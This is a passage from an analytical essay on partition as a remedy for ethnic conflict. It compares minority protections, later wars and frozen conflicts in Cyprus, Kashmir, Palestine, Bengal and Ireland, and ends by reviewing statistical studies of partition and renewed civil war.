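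Whether the League's leaders meant it this way is disputed. Daily Times' *The so called hostage theory* points out that the League's 1940 resolution asked for binding constitutional safeguards for minorities everywhere, and argues that the resolution envisaged these safeguards under a single constitution. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't rule out that the League's leaders made threats elsewhere.

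Arab News says the idea collapsed when partition emptied western Punjab and eastern Bengal of Hindus and Sikhs. This is true of the Punjab, but large minorities remained in both parts of Bengal, so the idea was properly tested there.

The idea that fear of retaliation across the border would protect both minorities failed within three years of partition. In December 1949, according to The Federal's *The tumultuous road that led to the Nehru-Liaquat pact*, policemen reportedly looking for communists killed a Hindu in Khulna, and wider attacks on Hindus followed. Hindus in West Bengal took revenge on Muslims, thousands of whom fled east, and news of this led to massacres of Hindus in East Pakistan. Deterrence works only if potential attackers care about the hostages and expect to be blamed for what happens to them. A rioter in Calcutta lost nothing when a mob in Khulna retaliated, and many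 of the attackers were refugees who already had a grievance.

### The Nehru–Liaquat Pact

The prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Jawaharlal Nehru and Liaquat Ali Khan, signed an agreement in Delhi on 8 April 1950 to stop the violence. The agreement, reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *Full Text of 1950 Official Agreement Between India and Pakistan on Minorities* (2014), promises minorities equal citizenship, physical security and equal access to public office. It says they owe loyalty to the state where they live and should take complaints to its government, not to the other country's.

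For Bengal and Assam the two governments went further, agreeing to punish rioters, help find abducted women and refuse to recognise religious conversions made during riots. Migrants who came back by the end of 1950 could recover their homes and land. The cabinets of East Bengal, West Bengal and Assam would each include a minister from the minority. Each province would also have a commission to report on breaches, chaired by a provincial minister and with one member from each community. Provinces would normally carry out recommendations that both an Indian and a Pakistani central minister supported, and the prime ministers would settle disagreements.

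Raghavan (2019), in *Partition*, traces this arrangement to the minority treaties of the League of Nations and stresses that it made each government answerable to the other. This is in tension with the clause under which minorities were to complain only to their own government. The negotiators wanted outside supervision without the suspicion of disloyalty it usually brings.

The immediate results were good. Scroll.in reports that rioting stopped in Calcutta and that the net movement of Hindus into West Bengal slowed. *Let's Return to Our Own Home* (Khan, 2023) quotes a February 1951 estimate by West Bengal's governor that 750,000 of 1.1 million Muslim migrants had returned, as had 1.2 million of 3.5 million people who had come from the east.

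Getting a house back was harder, because a refugee family was often living in it by then. In June 1950 fourteen Muslim families returned to a village in Nadia district. Hindu refugees stabbed some of them and looted their belongings, and eight of the families left again. By 1965 officials had restored property in 12,606 of the 35,364 claims under West Bengal's law on returning migrants and rejected nearly all the others. By 1957 owners had recovered property in another 15,500 cases through private deals.

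The pact had no neutral judge and no penalty for breaking it. Its commissions could do little unless both governments agreed, which happened less often as relations worsened. Jogendranath Mandal, a Hindu who was Pakistan's law minister, resigned in October 1950 and moved to India, complaining that Hindus were still unsafe. From October 1952 travellers needed passports and visas, which made returning much harder. During the 1965 war Pakistan declared the property of people who had gone to India "enemy property" and seized it. Many Hindus who had stayed lost land under the same rules. In the 1971 war Pakistani forces singled out Hindus, whom many Pakistanis blamed for Bangladesh's secession.

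Hindus were 13.5 per cent of Bangladesh's population in 1974 and are about 8 per cent today. The statistics bureau attributes the decline to emigration and smaller families, according to The Business Standard's *Population of minority religions decrease further in Bangladesh*. The pact's text no longer protects them, because Pakistan has not governed the territory since 1971. In 2025 Pakistan also announced that it was holding all its agreements with India in abeyance, according to Outlook India's *From Indus Water Treaty To Lahore Declaration*. But the treatment of minorities is still a diplomatic matter between India and Bangladesh. After Bangladesh's government fell in August 2024, India protested about attacks on Hindus, and Bangladesh's new leaders accused Indian media of exaggerating them.

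India's Muslims had stronger legal protection. The 1950 constitution gave them equal rights, enforceable in court, and they could vote in competitive elections. Their share of the population has grown, reaching about 15 per cent in 2020 according to a Pew Research Center projection cited by BOOM. The growth mostly reflects larger families, so it does not prove they were treated well, but it does show that they did not leave as the Hindus of East Bengal did.

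Equal rights have not given India's Muslims equal power or safety. The constitution's drafters dropped reserved seats for religious minorities, and Muslims won only 24 of the 543 seats in the lower house in 2024. Riots in Gujarat in 2002 killed more than 1,000 people, most of them Muslims. A 2019 law offers faster citizenship to migrants from Pakistan, Bangladesh and Afghanistan who belong to one of six named religions, which do not include Islam. The government says the law offers refuge to minorities whom partition left in danger, while critics say it makes religion a test of belonging in India.

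### Arab citizens of Israel

About 160,000 Arabs remained in Israel in 1949. They became citizens and could vote from the first election, but most lived under a military government until December 1966. Under emergency regulations inherited from Britain, Arabs needed a permit to leave their district, even for work, and commanders could impose curfews, banish individuals or close off land. Many who had fled to another village during the war could not go home, and the state treated them as absentees and took their property.

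The government said it needed these powers because the neighbouring states were hostile and people kept crossing the armistice lines. In October 1956, as war with Egypt began, border police at Kafr Qasim killed nearly 50 villagers who were coming home after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. A court convicted eight of the policemen, but all were free by 1960. The Israeli left and Menachem Begin's right-wing party both opposed military rule. No uprising followed when military rule ended, even during the war of June 1967. This suggests that the fear of disloyalty was greatly exaggerated, although supporters of military rule could answer that years of control had left the community poorly organised.

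Arab citizens of Israel now vote, sit in parliament and serve as judges, unlike Palestinians in the West Bank, who live under Israeli control without citizenship. In 2021 an independent Arab party joined a governing coalition for the first time. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the state could not allocate land to a community that admitted only Jews. Parliament later let small communities screen applicants for "social suitability", which in practice helps many of them keep Arabs out. A basic law of 2018 reserves national self-determination in Israel for the Jewish people and ended Arabic's status as an official language. Arab families are still far more likely to be poor than Jewish families, and criminals killed more than 200 Arab citizens a year from 2023 to 2025, which many blame on police neglect.

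### The few who stayed in Cyprus

Only a few hundred Greek Cypriots and Maronites (a small Christian community) still live in northern Cyprus. Most Greek Cypriots who stayed after 1975 lived in villages on the remote Karpas peninsula. The authorities restricted their movements, censored their schoolbooks and allowed no Greek secondary school until 2004, so families with older children had a strong reason to leave. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey was responsible for this discrimination. In 2014 it ordered Turkey to pay the Karpas residents 60 million euros, but Turkey had not paid a decade later.

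Perhaps one or two thousand Turkish Cypriots live in the south. One of them, Ibrahim Aziz, could not vote in parliamentary elections because the 1960 constitution put the two communities on separate electoral rolls and the Turkish one no longer operated. He won a case against Cyprus at the European Court of Human Rights in 2004, and the republic changed its law in 2006.

### Which protections worked, and when

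A minority's size is a poor predictor of war. Catholics made up a third of Northern Ireland's population for nearly fifty years before the conflict began. Arabs have always been between a tenth and a quarter of Israel's population and have not fought a civil war against it. Hindus in East Pakistan were numerous and badly treated, but India usually accepted them, and millions left instead of fighting. Catholics also left Northern Ireland faster than Protestants did, which largely offset their higher birth rate until the 1960s. Cyprus fits Kaufmann's theory better, since its remaining minorities are too small to seem threatening.

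Written guarantees failed when nobody would enforce them. The act that created Northern Ireland banned laws that discriminated by religion, but this did not stop officials from quietly rejecting Catholic applicants. In 1922, Britain had the power to block the abolition of proportional representation. It delayed the bill for two months, then gave way when the Belfast government threatened to resign. The British government had worked hard to get out of Irish affairs and did not want to take over again.

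Courts have helped most when individuals brought specific claims in states that obey court rulings. Aziz got his vote because Cyprus wanted to remain in good standing in Europe, whereas Turkey could ignore a much larger judgment. Courts have been less effective when a parliament changes the law after losing a case, as in the dispute over Israeli land.

A neighbouring state can help its kin if it gives up its claim to the territory. While Dublin claimed the north, unionists could treat any Irish complaint about discrimination as part of a plan to annex them. From 1985 Britain gave Ireland a formal consultative role in Northern Ireland, despite furious unionist protests, and the two governments later jointly sponsored the 1998 talks. Austria similarly pressed Italy over South Tyrol at the United Nations in 1960 without demanding the province back, and formally declared the dispute settled in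 1992. Pakistan's claim to Kashmir has hurt Muslims elsewhere in India, whose opponents routinely accuse them of sympathy with Pakistan.

A guaranteed share of government protected Catholics in Northern Ireland more effectively than any earlier promise, because their representatives could block a hostile decision before anyone had to complain about it. However, this protection depends on the minority's size. A community of 40 per cent can bring a government down, but the few hundred Greek Cypriots in northern Cyprus can turn only to the courts, the United Nations peacekeepers who visit them and the government in the south.

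## Wars and frozen conflicts after partition

United Nations soldiers in Cyprus patrol a ceasefire line that has held since August 1974. Supporters of partition call it a success because hardly anyone has died in fighting between the communities since then, while critics call it a failure because the two sides have never agreed on a settlement.

The two camps measure different things. One can judge a partition by how many people die afterwards, whether war returns, or whether the parties reach an agreement. Diplomats call a conflict frozen when large-scale fighting has stopped without a settlement. The table applies all three measures to each case, starting from the end of the fighting that accompanied partition. The death count for Cyprus comes from Lindley (2007), *Historical, Tactical, and Strategic Lessons from the Partition of Cyprus*, and the others are commonly cited estimates.

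| Case | Later deaths | Later war between the sides | Agreed settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, from August 1974 | Fewer than 20 in and along the buffer zone by 2007 | None | None |
| India and Pakistan, from 1949 | More than 40,000 in Kashmir since 1989, besides those killed in wars | 1965, 1971 and 1999 | None on Kashmir |
| Israel, the Palestinians and neighbouring states, from 1949 | More than 70,000 in Gaza alone from October 2023 to late 2025 | Repeated | With Egypt (1979) and Jordan (1994), but not with the Palestinians |
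| Ireland, from 1923 | About 3,500 in the Northern Ireland conflict | None between the two states | 1998 |

Ireland reached a settlement after three decades of conflict that killed thousands of people. Cyprus has had very few deaths since its partition, but it still has no settlement.

### Cyprus under the constitution of 1960

In the 1950s most Greek Cypriots wanted *enosis*, or union with Greece. Almost 96 per cent voted for it in a referendum that their church held in 1950, although Lindley notes that the church threatened to excommunicate anyone who stayed away. Turkish Cypriots feared becoming a tiny minority in Greece, so their leaders demanded *taksim*, the division of the island between Greece and Turkey. In 1955 the Greek Cypriot guerrilla group EOKA rose against British rule, and Britain recruited Turkish Cypriots as auxiliary police to fight it. Turkish Cypriots also formed their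 own armed group. About 600 people died in the revolt, some of them killed by their own side.

The Treaty of Guarantee, part of the 1959–60 settlement in Cyprus, prohibited both union with another state and partition. It also allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey to act jointly or separately to restore the agreed order. Another treaty stationed 950 Greek and 650 Turkish soldiers on the island. A quarrel between Greek and Turkish Cypriots could therefore easily draw in Greece and Turkey, both much larger countries.

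The constitution shared power through quotas and vetoes:

- The president was a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security.
- Turkish Cypriots, who were about 18 per cent of the population, received 30 per cent of ministries, parliamentary seats and civil service posts, and 40 per cent of places in the army.
- Tax laws and changes to the electoral law needed a separate majority among each community's members of parliament.

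Turkish Cypriots held 15 of the 50 seats, and eight of those members could block a tax. They did so in 1961, complaining that the government was too slow to apply the civil service quota. The planned army never formed because the vice-president vetoed a proposal to mix the two communities in the same units. Both sides had been storing weapons since independence.

On 30 November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed thirteen amendments that would have weakened or abolished most of the quotas and vetoes. Greek Cypriots saw the changes as a way to make the state work, while Turkish Cypriots believed they would remove their only protection. Turkey rejected the proposals on 16 December, and fighting began in Nicosia five days later.

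Lindley concludes from this that rules strong enough to protect a minority as a group will also cause deadlock and resentment. Northern Ireland's power-sharing rules have often caused deadlock too, but without a return to war. The outcomes differed partly because Britain and Ireland sponsored those rules together, whereas Greece and Turkey each backed one side in Cyprus and had soldiers there.

### The enclaves and the quiet years

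The two communities in Cyprus had been separating long before 1963. Lindley reproduces counts of 346 mixed villages in 1891, 252 in 1931, 114 in 1960 and 48 in 1970, a fall from 43 to 10 per cent of all villages. He calls this one of the clearest examples of a security dilemma changing where people live. The figures support him best for the 1960s, when the decline was fastest, and less well for 1891 to 1931, when the number of mixed villages fell by nearly a hundred despite little violence between the communities.

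The geographer Richard Patrick, who studied the movement of Turkish Cypriots into enclaves in the 1960s, found that most refugees left after Greek Cypriots had killed, abducted or harassed Turkish Cypriots in their village or nearby. They usually fled to the nearest place with armed Turkish Cypriot guards, left furniture and food behind, and expected to be home within months. Some also moved because they thought Turkey was about to invade and might bomb Greek Cypriot areas. Greek Cypriots have often argued that Turkish Cypriot leaders herded their people into the enclaves to prepare for partition, but Patrick found that this happened in only a few places.

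The United Nations force in Cyprus had almost 6,400 soldiers in spring 1964, but it had to watch dozens of small front lines. In November 1967 Greek Cypriot forces attacked two villages and killed more than 20 Turkish Cypriots. Turkey prepared to invade, and American mediators persuaded Greece to withdraw thousands of soldiers it had sent beyond the treaty limit.

Violence between the communities then almost stopped until 1974. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl credit Turkish deterrence for this. Most of the remaining violence was among Greek Cypriots, as a new group called EOKA B attacked moderates who favoured a negotiated settlement.

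Turkish deterrence is a good explanation, but not the only one, since Turkey's threat to invade in 1964 did not prevent the attack of 1967. Many Turkish Cypriots now lived behind guarded lines, and even this partial separation may have helped, as a weaker version of Kaufmann's theory would predict. Greek Cypriot leaders also had less to fight for, because Makarios had said in early 1968 that union with Greece was not feasible for the time being, and the two communities began talks that June.

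### The coup and the invasion

On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens and its allies in Cyprus overthrew President Makarios and replaced him with Nicos Sampson, a former EOKA gunman. Union with Greece looked imminent. Turkish troops landed on 20 July, and within three days both Sampson and the government in Athens had fallen. In mid-August, after talks in Geneva failed, Turkey attacked again and extended its control to 37 per cent of the island.

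Lindley thinks Turkey's invasion of Cyprus was legal at first under the Treaty of Guarantee but became illegal when Turkey showed no intention of restoring the old order. Many lawyers doubt that the treaty ever authorised the use of force.

The sequence supports Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's view that outside intervention caused the war. That summer, army officers staged a coup and a foreign government responded, with no spiral of raids between neighbouring villages. Supporters of partition can still argue that Turkish Cypriots had good reason to fear Sampson and that those in scattered villages could not have defended themselves. In August, Greek Cypriot gunmen murdered about 200 villagers at Tochni and in three villages near Famagusta. These killings came after the invasion, so they can't have caused it, but they show that the danger was real. But fear of Sampson's government cannot explain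 Turkey's August offensive, because that government had fallen three weeks earlier.

### Whether the division saved lives

Kaufmann counts 12 deaths in Cyprus after partition. O'Leary objects that this count leaves out the Turkish invasion, and his objection is hard to answer. His figures are 6,000 Greek Cypriots killed and 2,000 reported missing, along with about 1,500 Turks and Turkish Cypriots killed.

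Kaufmann applied a stricter standard in *An Assessment of the Partition of Cyprus* (2007), under which a partition succeeds only if it causes fewer deaths than any alternative would have been expected to cause. He considers the net effect in Cyprus uncertain by this standard, because Turkey invaded so soon after the coup that nobody can know what Sampson's government would have done. He still guesses that without partition, violence would have kept recurring and more people would have died.

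About 500 people died in the fighting in Cyprus in 1963–64 and relatively few in the later clashes, an average of roughly 40 deaths a year from 1960 to 1974. At that rate, intercommunal violence would have taken nearly 190 years to kill the 7,500 people O'Leary counts for 1974, or a century if the true toll was only 4,000. Partition therefore saved lives only if it prevented something much worse than Cyprus had experienced since independence, such as a campaign of massacre or a later war between Greece and Turkey. Either was possible, but low death rates after 1974 do not show that either was likely.

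There is much better evidence that the line keeps the peace from day to day. The Lindley article compares peacekeeping before and after 1974. A force that once needed thousands of soldiers to watch enclaves all over the island could patrol a single buffer zone with about 900 by the mid-2000s. Most trouble occurred in places such as central Nicosia, where the zone is narrow and opposing soldiers can insult or harass each other. By 2005 the force recorded some 60 to 80 incidents a month, but few threatened security.

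The worst recent violence began in August 1996, when Greek Cypriot motorcyclists, encouraged by their government, broke into the buffer zone to challenge the division. Turkish Cypriots and Turks beat one man to death, and Turkish forces shot another after the first man's funeral. Lindley thinks the republic's leaders learned from this failure and the missile crisis of 1997 that provocation would not win them a settlement. If he is right, the calm since then has come partly from their weakness. He estimates that Turkish forces could conquer the rest of the island in about three days.

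In April 2003 Turkish Cypriot authorities opened crossing points, and people have since crossed millions of times with very little violence. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary contact between the communities is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about whether they could safely share a government, because everyone who crosses goes home to a side with its own police and army.

### The 2004 referendums and the talks since

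The most detailed plan to reunite Cyprus was the one Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, put to both communities in April 2004. It proposed a loose federation of two states and would have cut the Turkish Cypriot share of the island from 37 to 29 per cent. About two-thirds of the 180,000 displaced Greek Cypriots could then have gone home, while Turkish Cypriots would have had to leave about 60 villages.

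The plan kept several features of the 1960 constitution. Each community would have had half the seats in the senate, and ordinary laws would have needed votes from at least a quarter of each side's senators. A six-member council with at least two Turkish Cypriots would have replaced the president, and its decisions would have needed the support of at least one council member from each community. The plan improved on the old constitution by letting the supreme court resolve some deadlocks. The court would have had three judges from each community and three foreigners.

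Almost 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriots voted for the plan, but almost 76 per cent of Greek Cypriots voted against it. Greek Cypriots objected that it limited refugees' return and allowed some Turkish troops to stay. They also had little to lose by refusing, because the European Union had already agreed to admit the republic a week after the vote. The EU had dropped a settlement as a condition of membership because it feared giving Turkey a veto, but in doing so it gave up most of its influence over the Greek Cypriot vote.

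Kaufmann thinks the long peace may have improved the chances of reunification, but a 2006 survey that Lindley cites suggests otherwise. It found that 48 per cent of Greek Cypriots preferred to live apart from Turkish Cypriots and 43 per cent preferred to live together. Among those aged 18 to 24, 63 per cent opposed coexistence, whereas 61 per cent of those over 65 supported it. The older group remembered mixed villages and may have owned houses in the north, while the younger group had grown up with the island divided. One survey can't separate the effects of division from those of schooling and political leadership, but a long freeze can clearly reduce both violence and the demand for a settlement.

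Lindley proposed recognising a smaller northern state and bringing both it and Turkey into the EU, where Cypriots could again live and own property on either side of the border. The plan has been unworkable for years because it depended on Turkey joining, and EU governments declared in 2018 that Turkey's membership talks had effectively come to a standstill.

Talks in Switzerland failed in 2017, largely because the parties could not agree on Turkey's troops and its right to intervene. In October 2025 Turkish Cypriots elected Tufan Erhürman, who supports a federation, in place of a leader who wanted two states. He met the republic's president, Nikos Christodoulides, on 9 November 2026. The republic's spokesman said afterwards that the two sides were now discussing method and substance, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus talks move towards new meeting with Guterres, government says* (2026).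 The two leaders also agreed to open two more crossing points. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York* (2026) reports that nine have operated since 2003 and that an earlier agreement to open four others was not carried out. Secretary-General António Guterres is due to meet both leaders on 10 December.

### Kashmir and the wars between India and Pakistan

A dividing line suspended the conflict in Cyprus, while partition in South Asia turned a conflict between communities into one between states with armies and, later, nuclear weapons.

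Radcliffe was not asked to divide Jammu and Kashmir because it was a princely state, and Britain left each prince to choose between India and Pakistan. About three-quarters of the people were Muslim, but the ruler, Hari Singh, was Hindu and put off the decision. In October 1947 he faced a Muslim revolt in the west and an invasion by tribal fighters from Pakistan. He joined India in return for military help, and the two new states went to war.

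A United Nations ceasefire took effect in Kashmir on 1 January 1949, leaving Pakistan with about a third of the territory and India with most of the rest, including the Kashmir Valley. The United Nations had called for Pakistan to withdraw its forces and India to withdraw most of its own, followed by a plebiscite. Neither withdrawal took place and the plebiscite was never held. Each government blames the other.

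O'Leary counts the wars over Kashmir among the harms of partition. A supporter of partition could answer that Kashmir became a problem because nobody applied the rule of contiguous majorities there, which assigned adjoining areas to India or Pakistan by their religious majority. That is a reasonable objection, but the princely states covered about two-fifths of British-ruled India's area, so any partition had to deal with them. This one did so by leaving the choice of country to each state's ruler, who in Kashmir was the maharaja.

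In August 1965 Pakistan sent thousands of infiltrators across the ceasefire line in Kashmir, expecting Kashmiris to rise in support, but few did. India responded by attacking across the Punjab border, and thousands of soldiers died before a ceasefire in September. The war of 1971 began over East Pakistan. The two governments met at Simla the following year, renamed the ceasefire line the Line of Control and promised to settle their differences peacefully. India has since insisted that only the two governments may deal with Kashmir, while Pakistan continues to appeal to the United Nations.

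The most prolonged violence came from inside Indian-held Kashmir. Many Kashmiris believed officials had rigged the 1987 state election. Young men took up arms afterwards, and from 1989 Pakistan trained and supplied many of them. Insurgents murdered officials and members of the Kashmir Valley's Hindu minority, most of whom fled in 1990. Indian forces detained, tortured and killed suspects. The line between the two countries hardly moved during these years, so counting only wars between them would leave out most of the deaths.

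### Nuclear deterrence and the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Some strategists expected the weapons to prevent war, since neither side could hope to win one. Others warned of the stability–instability paradox, in which a government that believes its opponent will avoid a major war feels freer to start a small one.

Events over the next few years gave some support to both views. In 1999 Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied heights on the Indian side of the line near Kargil. India drove them off but did not let its troops or aircraft cross the line, and about a thousand soldiers died. India and Pakistan have not fought a war on the scale of 1971 since the tests, but they have had repeated crises, usually after militants attacked Indian targets.

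On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a resort in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed a group backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement and asked for a neutral investigation. On 7 May India struck nine sites, some in Pakistan's Punjab, which it had not attacked since 1971. The two air forces fought, and both sides then used drones and missiles against military bases far from Kashmir. Dozens of people died before a ceasefire on 10 May. President Trump announced it and claimed credit, while India said the two armies had arranged it directly.

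Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, though they may have helped to end it after four days. Each recent crisis has gone further than the last. After an attack in 2016, India said it had sent soldiers just across the Line of Control. In 2019 it bombed a site inside Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it attacked Pakistan's most populous province. Indian leaders now say they will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war, which leaves them less room to hold back.

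### Water that the border could not divide

The day after the Pahalgam attack, India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. The treaty gave India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of the three western ones, which carry about four-fifths of the basin's water. It let India use the western rivers for limited irrigation and for hydroelectric dams that store little water. The treaty survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999, partly because it divided whole rivers, which left the governments fewer decisions to make together.

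India said its suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty would last until Pakistan credibly ended its support for cross-border terrorism. The treaty has no clause that lets one party suspend it, and in June 2025 an arbitration court ruled that India's decision did not remove the court's authority over disputes. India does not recognise the court, and its home minister said that month that India would never restore the treaty.

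India can't yet hold back the western rivers for long, because it lacks the reservoirs and canals. It can change the timing of the flow by filling or emptying dams, and it can withhold the data that Pakistani officials use to prepare for floods. Over the next decade or two, new dams would give it more control of the rivers. Pakistan has said it would regard any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war.

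Chapman and Roeder argue that sovereignty leaves former enemies with less to quarrel about. The partition of India is a difficulty for this argument. It ended joint decisions on taxes and cabinet posts, but it also made managing the Indus river system a matter of national survival for Pakistan, which is downstream. By December 2026 India and Pakistan had still not agreed on Kashmir, where several of the rivers rise or flow.

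### What the 1949 lines left undecided in Palestine

Israel's 1949 armistice agreements with its neighbours left it with about 78 per cent of the territory Britain had governed in Palestine. Under the agreements with Egypt and Jordan, the lines were military and did not settle anyone's territorial claims. Egypt held Gaza and Jordan held the West Bank, so there was no Palestinian government to negotiate with. For nearly two decades the main conflict was therefore between Israel and Arab states, although Palestinian raids and Israeli reprisals continued across the lines.

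In the war of June 1967 Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza, as well as Egypt's Sinai peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights. This brought the whole of the former mandate under one power again. Israel later returned Sinai to Egypt under their 1979 peace treaty, and its 1994 treaty with Jordan fixed the border between those two countries. Both treaties have lasted. They recognised borders between existing states, and neither required the parties to decide where a Palestinian state would lie.

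The Oslo agreements of 1993 and 1995 gave a new Palestinian Authority limited powers in parts of the West Bank and Gaza. They postponed the hardest questions for later talks:

- **The border.** Palestinian negotiators have sought a state on the pre-1967 lines with small exchanges of land. Israeli governments have wanted to keep at least the largest settlements, and many Israeli politicians now reject a Palestinian state altogether.
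- **Settlements.** About half a million Israelis live in the West Bank outside East Jerusalem, many more than in 1993. Most governments consider the settlements illegal, which Israel disputes.
- **Jerusalem.** Both peoples claim it as their capital, and places holy to Jews and Muslims stand on the same hill.
- **Refugees.** No agreement covers return or compensation.
- **Security.** Israeli leaders want lasting military control over the approaches to the country, while Palestinians argue that a state without control of its borders would not be sovereign.

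Talks at Camp David in 2000 failed to resolve these questions. An uprising began that autumn, and about 3,000 Palestinians and 1,000 Israelis died in it. Many Israelis concluded from the Oslo years that giving up territory had brought bombings, while many Palestinians concluded that negotiations had given Israel time to build more settlements.

Gaza is the most direct test of whether separating populations is enough to prevent war. Israel removed all its soldiers and roughly 8,000 settlers in 2005, which left no Jewish minority in Gaza and a fortified fence along the boundary. Hamas, an Islamist movement that rejects Israel's legitimacy, took control in 2007, and several wars followed. On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas broke through the fence, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Gaza's health ministry, which does not distinguish fighters from civilians, had counted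 more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths in the resulting war by the end of November 2025.

The two populations were separated about as completely in Gaza as in Cyprus, so the outcome counts heavily against any claim that separation alone brings peace. It is weaker evidence against Chapman and Roeder, because they think separation works badly without sovereignty, which Gaza never had. Israel controlled its airspace, its coast and most of its crossings, and restricted trade to weaken Hamas and keep out weapons. Critics of the blockade say it made Gaza desperate, and its defenders say that full sovereignty would have given Hamas a stronger army.

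A ceasefire began in October 2025, with Israeli troops still holding about half of Gaza. In November the Security Council approved an international force and a transitional authority under an American plan that made any path to statehood conditional. By then more than 150 countries had recognised a Palestinian state, including Britain, which had first proposed partition. Despite this recognition, the state still has no agreed border in December 2026.

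### Conflicts inside the new states

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl argue that an assessment of partition should include new conflicts within each successor state as well as wars between the separated populations, because people often divide along new lines once the old opponent has gone. Losing territory can also bring down governments, as it did in Pakistan in 1971 and in Greece in 1974. It is hard to decide which later conflicts partition caused.

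The Irish Civil War of 1922–23 is a doubtful case of a war caused by partition. It killed about 1,500 people in the Free State, where supporters of the 1921 treaty fought republicans who had expected complete independence. In the parliamentary debates on the treaty, members argued much more about the oath of fidelity to the king than about the northern border, partly because many expected the boundary commission to shrink Northern Ireland. The same quarrel could have broken out even if Britain had offered dominion status to the whole island.

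In Pakistan, partition was much more directly responsible for the structure that failed. The new state had two wings separated by about a thousand miles of India. More than half the population lived in the east and mostly spoke Bengali, but the army and civil service came mainly from the west. The government's attempt to make Urdu the only national language led to deadly protests in Dhaka in 1952. In December 1970 a Bengali party, the Awami League, won a majority in the national assembly by taking nearly every eastern seat. The military ruler, Yahya Khan, postponed the assembly, and on 25 March 1971 the army began killing Bengali activists, students and Hindus.

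Estimates of the dead in Bangladesh's 1971 war of independence run from tens of thousands to three million. Many historians favour a figure in the hundreds of thousands, and if they are right, the war may have been as deadly as the partition of 1947. About ten million people fled to India, which armed Bengali guerrillas and entered the war in December. Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered within two weeks, and Bangladesh became independent. Most of the killers and most of the victims were Muslims, whom the Muslim League had described as one nation.

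Bangladesh and Pakistan have not fought since 1971, so the case can also be used as evidence for separation. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl warn against reading much into this, because India lies between the two countries and neither army could easily reach the other.

In north-east India the effects of partition were slower and more uneven. The border with East Pakistan left the region joined to the rest of India by a strip of land about 20 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Bengali refugees also moved into hill areas whose inhabitants had no part in the dispute between Hindus and Muslims. In Tripura, tribal peoples fell from about half the population in 1941 to under a third by 1981, and many lost their land. Armed groups formed to drive the newcomers out, and the insurgency lasted for decades. Fear of Bengali immigration also led to a mass movement in Assam, where mobs killed about 2,000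 Muslims around Nellie in one day in February 1983.

Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl list the Naga rebellion of the 1950s as another result of partition, but the evidence is much weaker than for Tripura, where one can trace the loss of land to the refugees and the refugees to the border. Naga leaders had asked Britain as early as 1929 to leave them out of any future Indian government, and they declared independence the day before India did. They would probably have resisted an undivided India too.

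## What statistical comparisons of civil wars show

Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus can't show what partition does on average. Writers return to them because they are famous, and a partition that ends in disaster becomes famous more easily than a quiet one. All four had also been under British rule. None can be paired with a country that had a similar war and stayed whole, so the 1965 war between India and Pakistan doesn't show whether an undivided India would have done better.

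Since 2000 several political scientists have listed the civil wars fought after the Second World War, marked those that ended in partition and checked how often fighting returned. They disagree, largely because their lists contain only 7 to 22 partitions, so reclassifying one or two wars can change the result.

### Counting every civil war

*Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (Sambanis 2000) lists 125 civil wars since 1944, each with more than 1,000 deaths. It counts 21 that ended in partition, defined as any outcome that changed both borders and where people lived, with or without international recognition. The 21 therefore include Korea and Taiwan as well as Bangladesh. Cyprus appears twice because the enclaves had already partly divided the island by the mid-1960s. Sambanis leaves out Ireland because economic data from before 1945 are scarce.

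| Time since the war ended | New war after partition | New war after other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 of 21 (24%) | 27 of 104 (26%) |
| 5 years | 5 of 19 (26%) | 24 of 95 (25%) |
| 10 years | 5 of 11 (45%) | 24 of 70 (34%) |

The totals shrink because some wars had ended too recently to be tracked for the longer periods. The rates are almost identical at two and five years, and the gap at ten years is based on 11 partitions.

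Wars that end in partition may differ from other wars, so Sambanis also used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The other factors included the number of people killed or displaced, how long the war lasted, how it ended, national income and the ethnic mix. With these held constant, partition made peace after two years 2.7 percentage points less likely in ethnic wars and 8.8 points more likely in all civil wars. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Ending an ethnic war with a treaty instead of an informal truce raised the chance of peace by about 12 points.

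The least favourable result for partition came from the ten-year follow-up. Sambanis calls the link between partition and renewed war highly significant, but the p-value he reports is 0.07. If partition had no effect, a link at least that strong would appear about 7 per cent of the time, and most researchers want a figure below 5 per cent. He also found weak evidence that partition reduces violence short of war, but it disappeared with small changes to the model.

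### Recognised states or separated populations

Supporters of partition objected that Sambanis had put very different outcomes in one category. Chapman and Roeder kept 72 wars and counted only seven partitions, all of which had produced recognised states: India and Pakistan, Israel, Bangladesh, Namibia, Eritrea, Bosnia and Croatia. Violence returned within two years in one of the seven cases (14 per cent), the partition of Palestine. The rate was 50 per cent after de facto separation, 63 per cent in unitary states and 67 per cent under autonomy.

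Five of the seven cases were secessions along existing boundaries. Only India and Palestine were divided along new borders, and one of those two is the case that failed. The result is therefore much better evidence about recognising an existing province or republic than about drawing a new line through mixed territory.

Chapman and Roeder also tested whether partition turns civil wars into wars between states. They compared pairs of countries that had once belonged to the same state with other pairs, and found no statistically significant difference in how often they had military disputes. In all three estimates, however, the pairs that had once shared a state had more disputes, and the largest difference was only a little short of significance.

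In *Partitioning to Peace*, Johnson (2008) tested Kaufmann's claim that what matters is how completely the populations separate. He built an index from three percentages: the minority's share of the original state's population before the war, its share of the population in what remained of that state afterwards, and the old majority's share of the new state's population.

index = 100 × (original minority − minority left in the old state − minority in the new state) ÷ original minority

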